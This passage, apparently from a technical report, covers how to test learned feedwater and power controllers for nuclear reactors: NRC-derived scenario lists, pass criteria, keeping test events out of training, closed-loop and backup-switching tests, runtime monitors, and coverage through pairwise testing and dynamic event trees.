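System A needed at least six more scenarios. The team found nothing suitable among the TEST, BASICS and CODE types, so it took ten events from LICENSING, the lowest-ranked type, for a total of 16. They included a loss of feedwater, a control rod drop, a steam pipe break and two disturbances in which the reactor failed to scram.

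The team said it took at least one event from each group in the NRC's guidance. But none of the ten scenarios begins with an unwanted gain of coolant, such as emergency cooling starting by mistake, and none is an ordinary release from a subsystem, such as a dropped fuel assembly. Leaving out the release may not matter for System A, but leaving out the coolant gain is a gap. An owner could avoid such gaps with a grid that has one row per event group and one column per controller function.

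The second system, System B, monitors safety functions in pressurised water reactors for the NRC's emergency centre. Its 26 scenarios are a better starting point for a learned feedwater controller. They include the overcooling at Rancho Seco in 1985, which involved a loss of power to the plant's integrated control system, and a steam generator that boiled dry at Indian Point 2 in 1988.

Mirsky and colleagues call the procedure effective, meaning that it produced sensible lists. They report no results from running the scenarios on either system, so the trial doesn't show whether 16 would have been enough to find the faults in System A.

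### Accepting or rejecting a result

Under the same procedure, the tester accepts a result that agrees reasonably closely with the source of the expected result. If the agreement depends on explanations, extrapolations or interpolations, the tester accepts the result conditionally. The tester rejects a result that differs significantly from the source without an adequate reason.

These rules suit a physics program better than a learned controller. If a physics program predicts a pressure peak of 2,650 psi and the plant recorded 2,630, an engineer might explain the difference by the known error of the pressure gauge. But a learned controller is not meant to match the old controller closely, and one that opens the valve earlier may be better even if it disagrees with every record.

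The pass condition for a controller should be a limit on the plant, such as the highest permitted pressure or the lowest permitted water level, and the engineer should write it down before the run. A criterion like "reasonably close" sets no numerical limit, so a team that has spent a year training a controller will be tempted to judge its results close enough.

Conditional acceptance of an odd result from a neural network should also be allowed only if the cause lies outside the network, such as a wrong valve speed in the simulator. The engineer would then correct the simulator and repeat the run. This criterion is stricter because an engineer can explain an expert system's odd result by finding the rule that produced it, whereas an explanation of a neural network's result is likely to be a rationalization.

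### What carries over to a learned controller

Mirsky and colleagues argue that their guidance applies to both AI and conventional software, because a scenario tests what a system does regardless of its structure or how it was developed. The NRC summary extends the whole series to neural networks, on the grounds that developers write much of any AI system in ordinary programming languages.

The argument is right about how to run a scenario, since an engineer can simulate a steam generator's response to a turbine trip without knowing whether the controller is a formula, a set of rules or a network. It is less convincing about how much evidence a pass provides, because that depends on what the engineer already knows about how the system behaves in other cases.

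Consider a conventional proportional controller, whose valve command *u* is a linear function of its inputs *x*. If an engineer has tested it at two inputs *a* and *b*, then for any *λ* between 0 and 1

*u*(*λa* + (1 − *λ*)*b*) = *λu*(*a*) + (1 − *λ*)*u*(*b*).

Every command between the two tested inputs therefore lies between two commands that the engineer has seen. This doesn't prove that the level will stay within limits, because the plant itself is not linear. A neural network's commands are not, in general, bounded in this way. For example, a network could open the valve to 60% when the level is 4 points low and 70% when it is 6 points low, but only 20% when it is 5 points low.

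An expert system can also change its output abruptly, but only at thresholds written in its rules. If a rule applies below a level of 30%, an engineer can test at 29% and 31%. A network has no written thresholds, so engineers can't choose its test points this way. Measuring the space between tests is a question of coverage.

Other checks supplemented the 1995 scenarios. The NRC summary lists 153 conventional techniques for testing software and reports that they work well on every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which contains the rules. The project developed extra methods for the knowledge base, including a check of what the rules mean. System A's scenarios would have come after specialists had examined its rules. Specialists cannot examine a neural network's fitted numbers in the same way, so an owner who copies the figure of 16 scenarios without that earlier check is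 relying on them for much more than they were designed to do.

Mirsky and colleagues also proposed generating scenarios from the rules. A program would trace a path from rule to rule and describe the plant states along the way, and a specialist would look for anything unreasonable. They had not tried the method. It could work for a learned decision tree, which has branches to trace, but a neural network has no equivalent path.

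### Keeping test events out of training

A learned controller may have been trained on the same events that its testers choose. The events in Chapter 15 are well known, and the best plant events for testing are the best documented, so developers will want to train on both. If they train the controller on the Dresden 3 oscillations and the tester then runs the same event, a pass may show only that the network has fitted that event closely.

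Developers of an expert system could also write rules to suit the expected tests, but a reviewer would see a rule that applied only to one event. Such tailoring would not be visible to a reviewer in a neural network.

The simplest mistake is to divide the data by moment instead of by event. Suppose the developers have a ten-minute record with one measurement per second. They pick 20% of the 600 measurements at random for testing and train on the rest. Each test measurement has two neighbours, one second before and one second after, except at the ends of the record. The chance that at least one of them went into training is

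1 − 0.2² = 96%.

Plant conditions change little in a second, so if the data points from an event are divided at random between training and testing, almost every test point has a near copy in the training data. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the model will handle a new event. The developers should put each event entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

Simulated turbine trips from 100% and 99.5% power are nearly the same test, so the tester should withhold a whole range, such as every trip that starts between 60% and 75% power. The tester should also withhold some combinations of a trigger and a fault.

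A controller trained without any turbine trips will probably handle one badly, so the developers shouldn't withhold the most important events from training altogether. A reasonable compromise is to train on some versions of every event that the controller must handle, and to withhold versions with other starting states, severities and added faults. The tester can also withhold a few whole events that the controller is unlikely to encounter, to see how it behaves in an unfamiliar situation.

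Repeated use can also spoil a test scenario. If the controller fails a withheld event and the developers retrain it until it passes, that event has become part of the training. It is still useful as a regression scenario, but the tester needs a new withheld event to judge the retrained controller.

The 1995 procedure lets developers choose the test scenarios because someone else has already done extensive testing. That safeguard is weaker for a learned controller, so a separate team should choose the final scenarios and withhold them until the developers have frozen the network's parameters.

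### Conservative and realistic versions of an event

An engineer can run the same Chapter 15 event with pessimistic or realistic assumptions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains the purpose of each in a safety guide, and a learned controller needs to be tested with both.

The conservative version shows whether the safety systems can protect the plant by themselves. Analysts now usually combine a realistic physics program with unfavourable starting conditions and pessimistic assumptions about which equipment works. Under the IAEA guide, as in US practice, they count control action only where it would make the event worse, so this version can test only whether a controller does harm.

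The realistic version shows whether the control systems can stop a disturbance from becoming an accident and return the plant to normal operation, where possible without a scram. The analyst uses the best estimate of each starting condition and assumes that any equipment the event has not affected is available. Any benefit from a learned controller would appear in this version.

The IAEA guide recommends realistic analysis for anticipated operational occurrences and, as far as practicable, for severe accidents in which the core melts. For postulated accidents, which fall between these in severity, it rules out realistic analysis and calls for conservative analysis instead. An owner could still run a realistic analysis of one of these accidents, such as a steam pipe break, to see what the controller does, but could not substitute the result for the conservative analysis.

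Pessimistic assumptions can also mislead. The IAEA guide warns that they may cancel each other out, stop being pessimistic partway through an event, or produce an unrealistic order and timing of events. Unrealistic order and timing are a particular problem for a learned controller because it responds to patterns in its inputs. If the analyst's assumptions create a pattern that no plant could produce, the controller may pass or fail the test for a reason that would never arise in a real plant.

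The analyst should keep true and measured values separate. Analysts often start an event at 102% of licensed power to allow for a 2% error in the power measurement. In that case the reactor is at 102% but the instruments read 100%. The simulator should compute the physics at 102% and send the controller the 100% reading it would receive in the plant.

### A scenario sheet for a turbine trip

The sheet below applies this to a learned feedwater controller in a pressurised water reactor, using illustrative numbers. Suppose the reactor scrams after a turbine trip at high power, but below 50% power it can keep running and send its steam straight to the condenser.

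| | Conservative version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | True power 102%, measured power 100%; pressure, temperature and water levels at the ends of their bands that give the highest pressure peak | 40% power; everything else at typical values from plant records |
| Trigger | The turbine's steam valves close at once | The same |
| Added fault | The worst single failure in the protection system; steam cannot flow to the condenser and the pressuriser spray does not work | None in the first run; in the second, one level sensor sticks at its last reading |
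| Learned controller | Working in one run and holding its valves still in another; the worse result counts | Working in both runs |
| Expected end state | Reactor shut down, auxiliary feedwater removing the remaining heat, pressure stable | Reactor still running, steam flowing to the condenser, water levels steady |
| Pass condition | Coolant pressure never exceeds 2,690 psi, the peak in the FSAR | No scram and no safety system starts; levels return to within 5 points of the setpoint in 20 minutes |
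| Withheld from training | This combination of starting state and fault | All turbine trips from 35% to 45% power |

Adding a stuck sensor to a test scenario goes beyond the IAEA's realistic analysis, which assumes that unaffected equipment works. The addition is worth making because a controller that relies heavily on one sensor may perform perfectly until that sensor fails. The calculation of the smallest fuel margin needs a separate scenario sheet because its worst starting conditions are different.

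Suppose the conservative runs give a peak pressure of 2,670 psi with the controller working and 2,690 psi with the valves held still. The controller passes, but the owner cannot claim the 20 psi improvement, because the analysis gives no credit for control action. If the peak with the controller working were 2,705 psi, perhaps because it cut the feedwater too early, the controller would fail this sheet.

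In the realistic version, suppose the controller passes the first run but, when the sensor sticks, lets the level fall far enough to cause a scram. The protection system would still keep the plant safe, but the controller would have failed at its main job because the plant should keep running through this disturbance.

If a controller passes the realistic version and fails only the conservative one, the engineer should first check whether the starting conditions could occur together, since the IAEA guide lets analysts exclude physically impossible combinations. If the conditions could occur together, the owner has to change the controller, limit its outputs or redo the safety analysis.

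## Testing the controller in closed loop, alone and with a backup

An engineer carries out the run described on a scenario sheet by connecting the controller to a plant simulator, so that each command changes the next measurements. A learned controller needs this closed-loop test because some of its failures appear only after its commands have been affecting the plant for minutes or hours.

### How the test works

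1. The engineer sets the simulator to the starting state on the scenario sheet.
2. The simulator converts the true plant state into instrument readings, with the noise, delay and bias of real instruments.
3. The controller turns the readings into a command, such as a valve position.
4. A model of the valve carries out the command no faster than the real valve could.
5. The simulator advances the plant by one time step, say one second, and starts the event at the scheduled moment.
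6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the plant is stable or the time runs out.
7. The engineer compares the whole record, including its worst moment, with the limits.

An open-loop test is easier to run than a closed-loop test. The engineer gives the controller recorded measurements and compares each of its commands with the one the expert gave at that moment, so a wrong command never affects the next measurement.

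### Why small errors can grow

Let *e*ₜ be the gap, at step *t*, between the water level under the learned controller and the level under the expert that it imitates. Suppose that the expert's commands would shrink any gap to 90% of its size at each step, and that the learned controller's copying error adds *δ*ₜ. Then

*e*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9 *e*ₜ + *δ*ₜ.

If the copying error stays at 0.1 percentage points, the gap settles at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 percentage point, which is ten times the copying error but probably harmless.

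The copying error usually rises as the plant moves away from the recorded states. Suppose it equals 0.1 + *k* × *e*ₜ, where *k* measures how quickly the copying gets worse. The gap then follows

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (0.9 + *k*) *e*ₜ + 0.1.

With *k* = 0.05, the gap settles at 2 points. With *k* = 0.15, the factor in front of *e*ₜ is 1.05, so the gap keeps growing and passes 5 points after 26 steps. An open-loop test would give a copying error of 0.1 points for all of these controllers, because the recordings contain only states close to the expert's path and the controllers differ only in states that the recordings lack.

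Engineers can lower *k* with DAgger (dataset aggregation), the retraining method described earlier, but it helps only in the states that the extra simulator runs visit.

### The Framatome study

*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) reports a closed-loop test of an imitating network on load-following, in which a plant raises and lowers its power to match demand on the grid. Researchers from Framatome, the French reactor builder, and Université Paris-Saclay published it in October 2026.

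Load-following is difficult partly because of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. After a power change, the amount of xenon shifts over several hours, and not evenly along the height of the core, so power can drift towards the top or the bottom. Engineers track this with the axial offset:

axial offset = (power in the upper half − power in the lower half) ÷ total power.

In the study, the axial offset always had to stay within 5 percentage points of a target. The controller could inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, or water, which dilutes the boron already in the coolant.

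The expert was an optimiser that simulated the core 30 minutes ahead, searched for the injections that kept the axial offset closest to its target without breaking the limit, and repeated the search as time moved on. It worked well but was slow. A simulated 48-hour run took about 348 seconds with the optimiser and about 20 seconds with a network in its place. Nearly all of those 20 seconds were spent simulating the core.

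For training data, the team simulated 260 runs of 48 hours with the expert controlling the plant under random but realistic demand patterns, and collected about 80,000 pairs of plant state and expert command. They then added 100 runs for each network using DAgger. Two of the networks processed all their inputs together, while the other two processed the slow quantities (xenon, iodine and boron), the fast quantities and the demand forecast separately before combining them. The team tested every network on 1,000 new 48-hour runs.

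| Network | Copying error | Runs within the limit, network alone | Runs within the limit, network supplying the optimiser's starting guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs together | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Inputs together, twice the size | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Inputs separate | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Inputs separate, internal signals made less alike | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |

#### The network alone

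The best network still broke the limit in 22 of 1,000 runs. If real demand resembled the test demand, that would be one breach about every three months of continuous load-following. Beja-Battais and colleagues describe most breaches as small but count any breach as a failure, which is the right criterion for an owner whose Chapter 15 calculations assume that the axial offset starts inside its band.

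In the failure they show in detail, demand was rising about 15 hours into the run when it suddenly dropped. The network let the axial offset fall below −5%. Such reversals happen on real grids, so an owner couldn't dismiss this test as artificial.

The copying error predicted these failures poorly. The first and third networks in the table had almost the same copying error, yet one broke the limit in 59 runs and the other in 22. The network with the smallest copying error broke it in 47.

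Some of that difference may be luck, because two trainings of the same network can give different controllers. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, therefore trained each design 20 times and tested every result on 500 runs. The two designs with separate inputs stayed within the limit almost equally often, in 97.4% and 97.0% of runs, so the earlier ranking of these two doesn't hold. The warning about copying error does still hold, because the larger network with combined inputs copied the expert more closely than the smaller one but stayed within the limit no more often (93.6% against 94.2%).

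#### The network as a starting guess

A good starting guess shortens an optimiser's search. When the network supplied only this guess, the optimiser still chose the final command, and three of the four networks gave no breaches in 1,000 runs. The time saving fell from a factor of about 17 to about 15%.

The fourth network gave four breaches, which shows that even a starting guess can do harm. This probably happened because the optimiser stops after 30 attempts at improvement, so a bad guess can leave it with a bad answer when the problem has many local solutions. An owner who adopted this arrangement would still have to test it with poor guesses.

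#### What the tests left out

The team drew the 1,000 new test runs from the same random generator as the training runs. None included an accident, a failed instrument or a failed pump. Changes in demand are part of normal operation, so the study tested no Chapter 15 event. It compared the networks with the optimiser and with one another, but not with a conventional controller.

The test was also easier than real operation in two ways. The simulator gave the networks the exact amounts of iodine and xenon in six layers of the core, which a plant can't measure directly and has to estimate. The optimiser also made its forecasts with the same equations that simulated the plant, so they were more accurate than they would be for a real core.

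An owner would also need to look at the controller's worst failure. The controller could add diluting water at up to 10 kg per second, and Chapter 15 already covers unwanted boron dilution in pressurised water reactors. If the FSAR's calculation assumes a slower dilution than the network can command, the owner has to redo the calculation or limit the flow.

### Other learned controllers tested in simulation

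Published tests of learned reactor controllers cover widely different tasks. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to move control rods. 이 (2023), in *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked on start-up and accident recovery. Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2024), in *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to set the angles of control drums, the rotating absorbers that some very small reactors use instead of rods.

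| Work | Task | Chapter 15 events | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Move two groups of rods to reach a new power | None | Two simple proportional rules | 97.4% of 2,000 runs ended within 5% of the target power; the rules managed 40.7% and 75.8% |
| 이 | Cool and depressurise the plant after a leak and scram | Loss of coolant | None | The plant reached the conditions for shutdown cooling in the one run shown |
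| Radaideh and colleagues | Balance power across the core at three points in its life | None | A second reinforcement learning method | Peak section about 0.2% above average, against a limit of 2% |

#### A language model that moves control rods

The language model has 360 million parameters. It receives the current and target power as text and outputs six numbers: a position, a start time and a speed for each of two groups of rods. The share of runs that ended within 5% of the target rose from 36.9% with 1,000 training examples to 97.4% with 100,000.

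In Lee and colleagues' test, a reactor simulator takes one command at the start and returns only the final power. They call the test closed-loop because the simulator checks the outcome, but the model never receives a new measurement, so its errors cannot build up. The score depends only on the final power, so a run in which power overshot by 20% and then came back would pass, although Chapter 15 limits apply at every moment.

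The worst runs matter most here, and the paper reports them inconsistently. It gives a worst error of under 2% but a 99th-percentile error of 7.22%, and 53 of the 2,000 runs missed the 5% band. Nearly all of these misses came when the model moved both groups of rods at once, which worked in only 23 of 75 attempts.

Results also depended on the rods' starting positions, which were the same throughout the main tests. Lee and colleagues then trained another version of the controller on two starting arrangements. It succeeded in 99.6% of runs from the usual arrangement and 90.3% from its mirror image, with a largest error of 21.2%. They acknowledge that the baselines were weak, since neither rule allowed corrections during a run.

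Their results also show that a model with a large copying error can still reach the right power. When the model had to match recorded rod commands, it often missed the position of one group by about 27 steps out of 180, but most of its runs reached the right power. Several rod movements can produce the same power, so a command that differs from the record may still be good.

#### A controller for the aftermath of a leak

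Only one study in this group tested a Chapter 15 event, a coolant leak in a simulated 990-megawatt pressurised water reactor. After the reactor scrammed, the controller had to bring the plant down to 170 °C and 29.5 kg/cm², where the shutdown cooling system can take over, without cooling it faster than 55 °C per hour or leaving a permitted region of pressure and temperature.

Fixed rules switched the pumps and heaters that the operating procedures cover clearly. A network trained by reinforcement learning controlled five other devices, including the steam dump valve and the safety injection pump. After more than 800 training runs, it completed the cooldown in the test.

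One successful run shows that the task is possible, but not how the controller would respond to a larger leak or a stuck valve. The choice of equipment is a harder problem because the Chapter 15 safety analysis relies on safety injection. An owner who let a network switch off the safety injection pump would have to show that the network meets the standards for a protection system.

The start-up tests in the same thesis are more informative because they include a fair baseline. They compared the learned controller with a conventional one tuned in two ways, by a standard recipe from the 1940s and by a learning program. The average error in coolant pressure was 0.32 kg/cm² for the conventional controller with the 1940s recipe, 0.28 for the learned controller, and 0.18 for the conventional controller with learned tuning. If the tests had used only the 1940s recipe as a baseline, the learned controller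 would have appeared more accurate. The learned controller did move the valves less often, which reduces wear.

An owner might conclude from this that learning is most useful for tuning a simple controller that a reviewer can still read. The evidence comes from only one task on one simulator without signal noise, but it is a good reason to ask for a well-tuned conventional baseline in every study.

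#### A search with no feedback over time

Radaideh and colleagues treated control as a search for good drum settings when the core is new, after two years and after four. They took the fuel's composition at each point from a calculation that held every drum at 90°, so the settings chosen for a new core could not affect the fuel two years later. The method solves a design problem but provides no evidence about transients.

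None of these controllers ran a reactor outside a simulator, unlike the power control experiment at Purdue.

### Limiting what the controller can command

A fixed limit on the output, such as the cap on feedwater flow described earlier, must be tight enough for the worst plant state, so it is tighter than necessary in all other states. The same is true of a fixed limit on how fast the output may change.

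A reference governor adjusts the limit to the present state. It sits between the learned controller, which proposes a target, and the conventional controllers, which carry the target out. If *v* is the target now in force and *r* is the proposed one, the governor passes on

*v*new = *v* + *κ*(*r* − *v*),

where *κ* is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which a forecast of the plant stays within every limit. Suppose the plant is at 80% power and the network asks for 100%. If the forecast shows that anything above 92% would need too much flow from a pump, the governor sets *κ* to 0.6 and passes on 92%.

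*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement for a simulated reactor cooled by molten salt. A network trained by reinforcement learning proposes power levels that reduce wear on the pumps, and a governor enforces limits on pump flow and temperature. Ordinary controllers then move the rods and set the pump power.

A governor restricts the controller less than a fixed limit does, but it depends on an accurate forecast. The owner therefore has to validate the forecasting model as well, and a model fitted to normal operation may fail in a disturbance, when the governor is needed.

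### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Learned controllers tend to fail in states unlike their training data, so an engineer can add a monitor that measures how unusual the present readings are. Checking that each reading lies within its training range catches some of these states but misses unusual combinations. For example, full reactor power and low feedwater flow may each be within range, but together they mean that something has gone wrong.

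A common measure of unusual combinations is the Mahalanobis distance *d*. For two readings, let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its training average, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. Then

*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²).

Suppose power and feedwater flow have a correlation of 0.98. If both are one standard deviation above average, *d* is about 1. If power is one standard deviation above average and flow is one below, *d* is 10, although neither reading is unusual by itself. A monitor with a threshold of *d* = 5 would act only in the second case.

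However, how familiar a situation is does not determine whether it is safe. The Framatome networks broke their limit in 2% to 8% of runs that came from the same generator as their training data, so a monitor of this type might have missed many of those failures. Such a monitor may also raise an alarm at the start of almost every serious disturbance, which is acceptable only if the backup controller can handle the disturbance from that moment.

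### Checking each command and switching to a backup

The longer Framatome study used a more direct check. Before applying each command, the program simulated the network's planned commands over the next 30 minutes. If the axial offset stayed within its limit throughout, the program applied the command to the plant. Otherwise it used the slow optimiser for that step.

| Test | Network alone | Network with backup | Steps that went to the backup |
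|---|---|---|---|
| 500 runs like the training data | 93.6–97.4% within the limit | 99.8–99.9% | About 1.6% |
| 175 runs with sudden reversals of demand | 10.2–25.6% | 98.5–98.7% | 3.1% |

The reversals were unlike anything in the training data, and no network could handle them alone. With the backup, every network stayed within the limit in more than 98% of runs, and the combination was still 4.8 times faster than the optimiser alone. It was 6.8 times faster when demand resembled the training data.

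Beja-Battais and colleagues also found that, with the backup, the networks were almost equally safe but still differed in control quality. This is encouraging for a safety case because the owner can focus the proof on the check and the backup, and the network then matters mainly for performance.

But the backup restricts how well the combined system can perform. The optimiser scored 100% because the team chose test runs in which it kept within the limit. On 500 harsher demand patterns that the optimiser could not follow either, the networks alone exceeded the limit by 20% to 44% more than the optimiser did. With the backup, they did about as badly as the optimiser.

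The remaining failures probably all occur because a plan can be safe for 30 minutes and still leave the core in a state from which no later command can keep it within the limit. To prevent this, the check would have to accept only plans that end in a state from which the backup can always recover. The team could not compute the set of such states for a system with 22 changing quantities, a task related to reachability proofs. The check also depends on an accurate simulation of the plant.

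### Whether the backup can act in time

Any switch to a backup takes time, and the plant keeps drifting meanwhile. If *v* is the rate of drift, *E* is how much further the plant moves while the backup brings it under control, and *M* is the margin to the limit when the monitor's threshold is crossed, then the owner has to show that

*v* × (detection delay + switching delay) + *E* < *M*.

In a hypothetical steam generator, the monitor's threshold is a level of 35% and the protection system scrams the reactor at 20%, so *M* is 15 points. The monitor takes 10 seconds to confirm that the reading is not noise, and the switch and the valve take another 5. The backup then slows the fall by 0.02 points per second every second, so the level drops a further *v*² ÷ (2 × 0.02) = 25*v*² points before it stops falling.

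| Feedwater flow under the learned controller | Drift *v* (points per second) | Fall during the delays | Fall during recovery | Total | Scram avoided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of what is needed | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.8 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 13.8 | Yes |
| None | 1.0 | 15 | 25 | 40 | No |

Doubling the drift doubles the fall during the delays but quadruples the fall during recovery. If the learned controller shuts the valve completely, even an instant switch would fail, because the level would fall 25 points during recovery alone. A faster monitor can't prevent this, but an output limiter that keeps feedwater at or above half of the steam flow would hold the drift to 0.5 points per second or less, which gives the backup enough time. The lower limit has to follow the steam flow, or feedwater would overfill the steam generator after a scram.

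In this example, failure means an unnecessary scram, and the protection system still keeps the fuel safe. The same inequality applies to the operating band assumed in Chapter 15, where the margin may be only a few points and leaving the band does not trigger a scram.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor receives a true reading. If the level sensor sticks at 50%, the learned controller may underfeed the steam generator while a monitor on the same sensor shows nothing wrong. The detection delay is then unlimited, so the monitor needs at least one measurement that the controller doesn't use.

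### False alarms

A monitor that checks the plant once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the plant will needlessly switch to its backup about 32 times a year. If the learned controller goes wrong once a year, only about 3% of the switches will be necessary. Operators who learn that the alarm is nearly always false may start to ignore it or ask for permission to turn it off.

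The engineer can raise the threshold or require several alarms in a row, but either change lengthens the detection delay. In the example above, a drift of 0.5 points per second leaves a margin of 1.2 points, which an extra 3 seconds of confirmation would use up. Repeated checks also help less than they seem to, because a slowly drifting instrument will set off every one of them.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the backup. In the Framatome tests, a false alarm only used extra computing time, because the optimiser's command was usually at least as good as the network's. In a plant whose backup is an older level controller, each false alarm loses the improvement the owner paid for and disturbs the water level.

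### Bad switching

Two controllers that each work well can still cause trouble when control passes from one to the other. A conventional backup adds up the level error over time, and it may keep doing so while the learned controller controls the valve. If the learned controller holds the level 1 point below the backup's setpoint for ten minutes, and the backup adds 0.05% of valve opening per point per second, the backup will have accumulated an unneeded 30% of valve opening by the time it takes over, so the valve will jump open and cold water will rush in.

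Engineers avoid the jump by continually resetting the accumulated term while the backup is idle, so that

accumulated term = present valve position − *K*ₚ × (level error).

The backup then starts from the valve's present position. This works well after a false alarm but badly after a real one, because the present position may be the error that triggered the switch. If the learned controller has shut the valve, for example, a smooth handover means the backup starts with it shut. A reasonable compromise is to start from a position calculated from the steam flow and limit how fast the valve moves there.

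Another danger is repeated switching. The backup restores the level, the monitor returns control because the readings are normal, and the learned controller drives the level away again. The resulting swings can be worse than those either controller would produce alone. The designer can impose a minimum time before control returns, or leave the backup in charge until an operator has found the cause. The second option is probably better for a nuclear plant, since a learned controller that has just failed should not resume until the failure is explained.

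The backup may also have to take over from a plant state in which it has never operated. Its qualification covers the states that arise under its own control, but a learned controller can leave the plant with an unusual combination of level, flow and valve position. The owner can't assume that years of good service with the old controller cover those states.

The handover therefore needs its own closed-loop tests. For the turbine trip on the earlier scenario sheet, the engineer could do 60 runs, each forcing the switch to the backup 5 seconds later than the last, to cover the first 5 minutes. Further runs would cover a monitor that never acts, a false alarm during steady operation, and the return of control to the learned controller. In the conservative version, the engineer would compare the worst result from all these runs with the FSAR.

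## Covering off-normal states

After running every scenario sheet and handover test, the owner still needs to know what share of the plant's off-normal behaviour those runs covered. To measure that share, the owner first has to define the full range of off-normal behaviour.

### Defining the tested domain

The tested domain is the set of conditions in which the owner claims the controller acts correctly. An engineer can describe each condition with seven entries.

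| Dimension | Example for a learned feedwater controller |
|---|---|
| Event | One of the feedwater pumps trips |
| Severity | The plant loses 40% of its feedwater flow |
| Initial power | 80% |
| Time in the fuel cycle | Near the end |
| Equipment fault | The feedwater valve moves at half its normal speed |
| Sensor fault | The level reading sticks |
| Timing | The reading sticks 30 seconds after the pump trips |

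The time in the fuel cycle matters because operators remove boron from the coolant as the fuel burns up. With less boron, a rush of cold feedwater raises reactor power more, so a valve command that is harmless in the first month can cause trouble in the last.

Coverage is the share of this domain that tests or proofs have reached, so an owner can raise it by shrinking the domain. A team that leaves drifting sensors out of the domain may report 100% coverage with less evidence than a team that includes them and reports 60%. The owner should therefore fix the domain before testing starts and justify each of its limits. During operation, the backup needs to take over outside those limits, because the owner has made no claim about the controller there.

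### Why Chapter 15 samples the domain thinly

Suppose an engineer leaves out severity and timing and allows 20 events, 5 power levels, 3 times in the fuel cycle, 4 sensor conditions and 3 equipment conditions. The number of combinations is

20 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 3,600.

If the applicant ran two calculations for each of the 20 events in Chapter 15 of the final safety analysis report (FSAR), one for coolant pressure and one for fuel margin, the report would contain 40 of the 3,600 off-normal cases, or about 1%. Simulating every case at each combination of three severities and four timings would take 43,200 runs. At ten minutes a run, one computer would need 300 days.

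The 40 cases are also bunched together, because the applicant's pessimistic starting states are often at high power. A learned controller's worst response may occur at 40% power with a drifting sensor, and the applicant had no reason to calculate that case.

### Combinatorial testing

Software testers often cover every pair of values instead of every combination, reasoning that many faults appear whenever two particular conditions occur together, regardless of the other conditions.

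1. The engineer divides each dimension into a few values.
2. The engineer strikes out impossible combinations, such as a turbine trip when the turbine is not running.
3. A program builds the list of tests, each time adding the combination that contains the most pairs not yet covered.
4. After each run, the engineer checks that the planned conditions really occurred.

The last step catches a common problem. If the plant scrams after 20 seconds and the sensor was due to fail after 30, the controller was not tested with that fault while the reactor was at power, so the pair still needs a test.

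In the example with 3,600 combinations, pairwise coverage needs at least 100 tests because each of the 20 events must be tested at each of the 5 power levels. If every combination is possible, 100 tests are also enough, because varying the other three dimensions across those tests can cover all the remaining pairs. The five tests for a feedwater pump trip might look like this.

| Initial power | Time in cycle | Sensor condition | Equipment condition |
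|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Beginning | All healthy | All working |
| 40% | Middle | Level reading stuck | Feedwater valve slow |
| 60% | End | Level reads 3 points high | Standby pump unavailable |
| 80% | Beginning | Steam flow signal lost | All working |
| 100% | Middle | All healthy | Feedwater valve slow |

The tests pair the pump trip with every sensor condition, but with the stuck level reading only at 40% power. A controller that fails only when the two occur together at full power would therefore pass. The 100 tests cover 100 of the 400 possible combinations of event, power and sensor condition (20 × 5 × 4), so they miss three out of four failures that need one particular value of each. Covering every group of three values would take at least 400 tests.

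This weakness matters more for a neural network than for ordinary software. A programmer writes a condition such as "if the pump has tripped and the level is low", which involves two quantities, so a pairwise test has a good chance of exposing a mistake in it. A network combines all its inputs in every command, so we have less reason to expect its faults to depend on only two. Pairwise testing also leaves the values between those chosen, such as 50% power, untested.

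An owner could reasonably start with the 100 tests and then cover every group of three for the events the controller influences most, such as feedwater disturbances.

### Dynamic event trees

Timing is hard to include in a list of combinations because the important moments depend on what the controller does. A conventional event tree has the same difficulty because the analyst fixes the order of its questions, such as "does the valve open?" and "does the backup pump start?", before running any simulation.

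In a dynamic event tree, the simulation determines when each branch occurs. The engineer writes the branching rules, such as considering a stuck valve whenever the controller orders a large movement. When a run meets a rule's condition, the program saves the state and continues one copy of the run for each possible outcome. Each copy runs until the plant stabilizes, the plant violates a limit or the run reaches its time limit. The saved state must include the controller's memory and any signals still in transit as well as the state of the plant, or the copies will not continue as the original run would have.

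In one example, a feedwater pump trips at 80% power. After 8 seconds the controller signals the feedwater valve to open further, and the program splits the run into one copy in which the valve moves and one in which it sticks. In the copy where the valve moves, the steam generator's water level has fallen 5 points after 25 seconds, and another rule splits that run into one copy with a healthy level sensor and one with a stuck sensor. With the stuck sensor, the controller keeps receiving a low reading and adds water until the steam generator overfills.

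If the sensor had stuck before the pump tripped, the reading would have frozen at its setpoint and the controller would have added too little water. The same fault can create opposite dangers when its timing shifts by half a minute, and a test list with a single entry for "level sensor stuck" would cover only one of them.

The tree grows quickly. Ten branch points with two outcomes each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. If the engineer allows at most two faults in a run, the number falls to

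1 + 10 + 45 = 56,

for no fault, one fault and two faults. The program also saves time by simulating the shared beginning of the runs only once.

A dynamic event tree covers only the faults that its branching rules allow. It handles sudden failures well, but a slowly drifting sensor has no natural branch point, so the engineer has to supply several start times and drift rates. The tree is also built for one version of the controller. If retraining changes when the controller moves the valve, the branch points shift and the program has to rebuild the tree.

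### Searching for the boundary of safe behaviour

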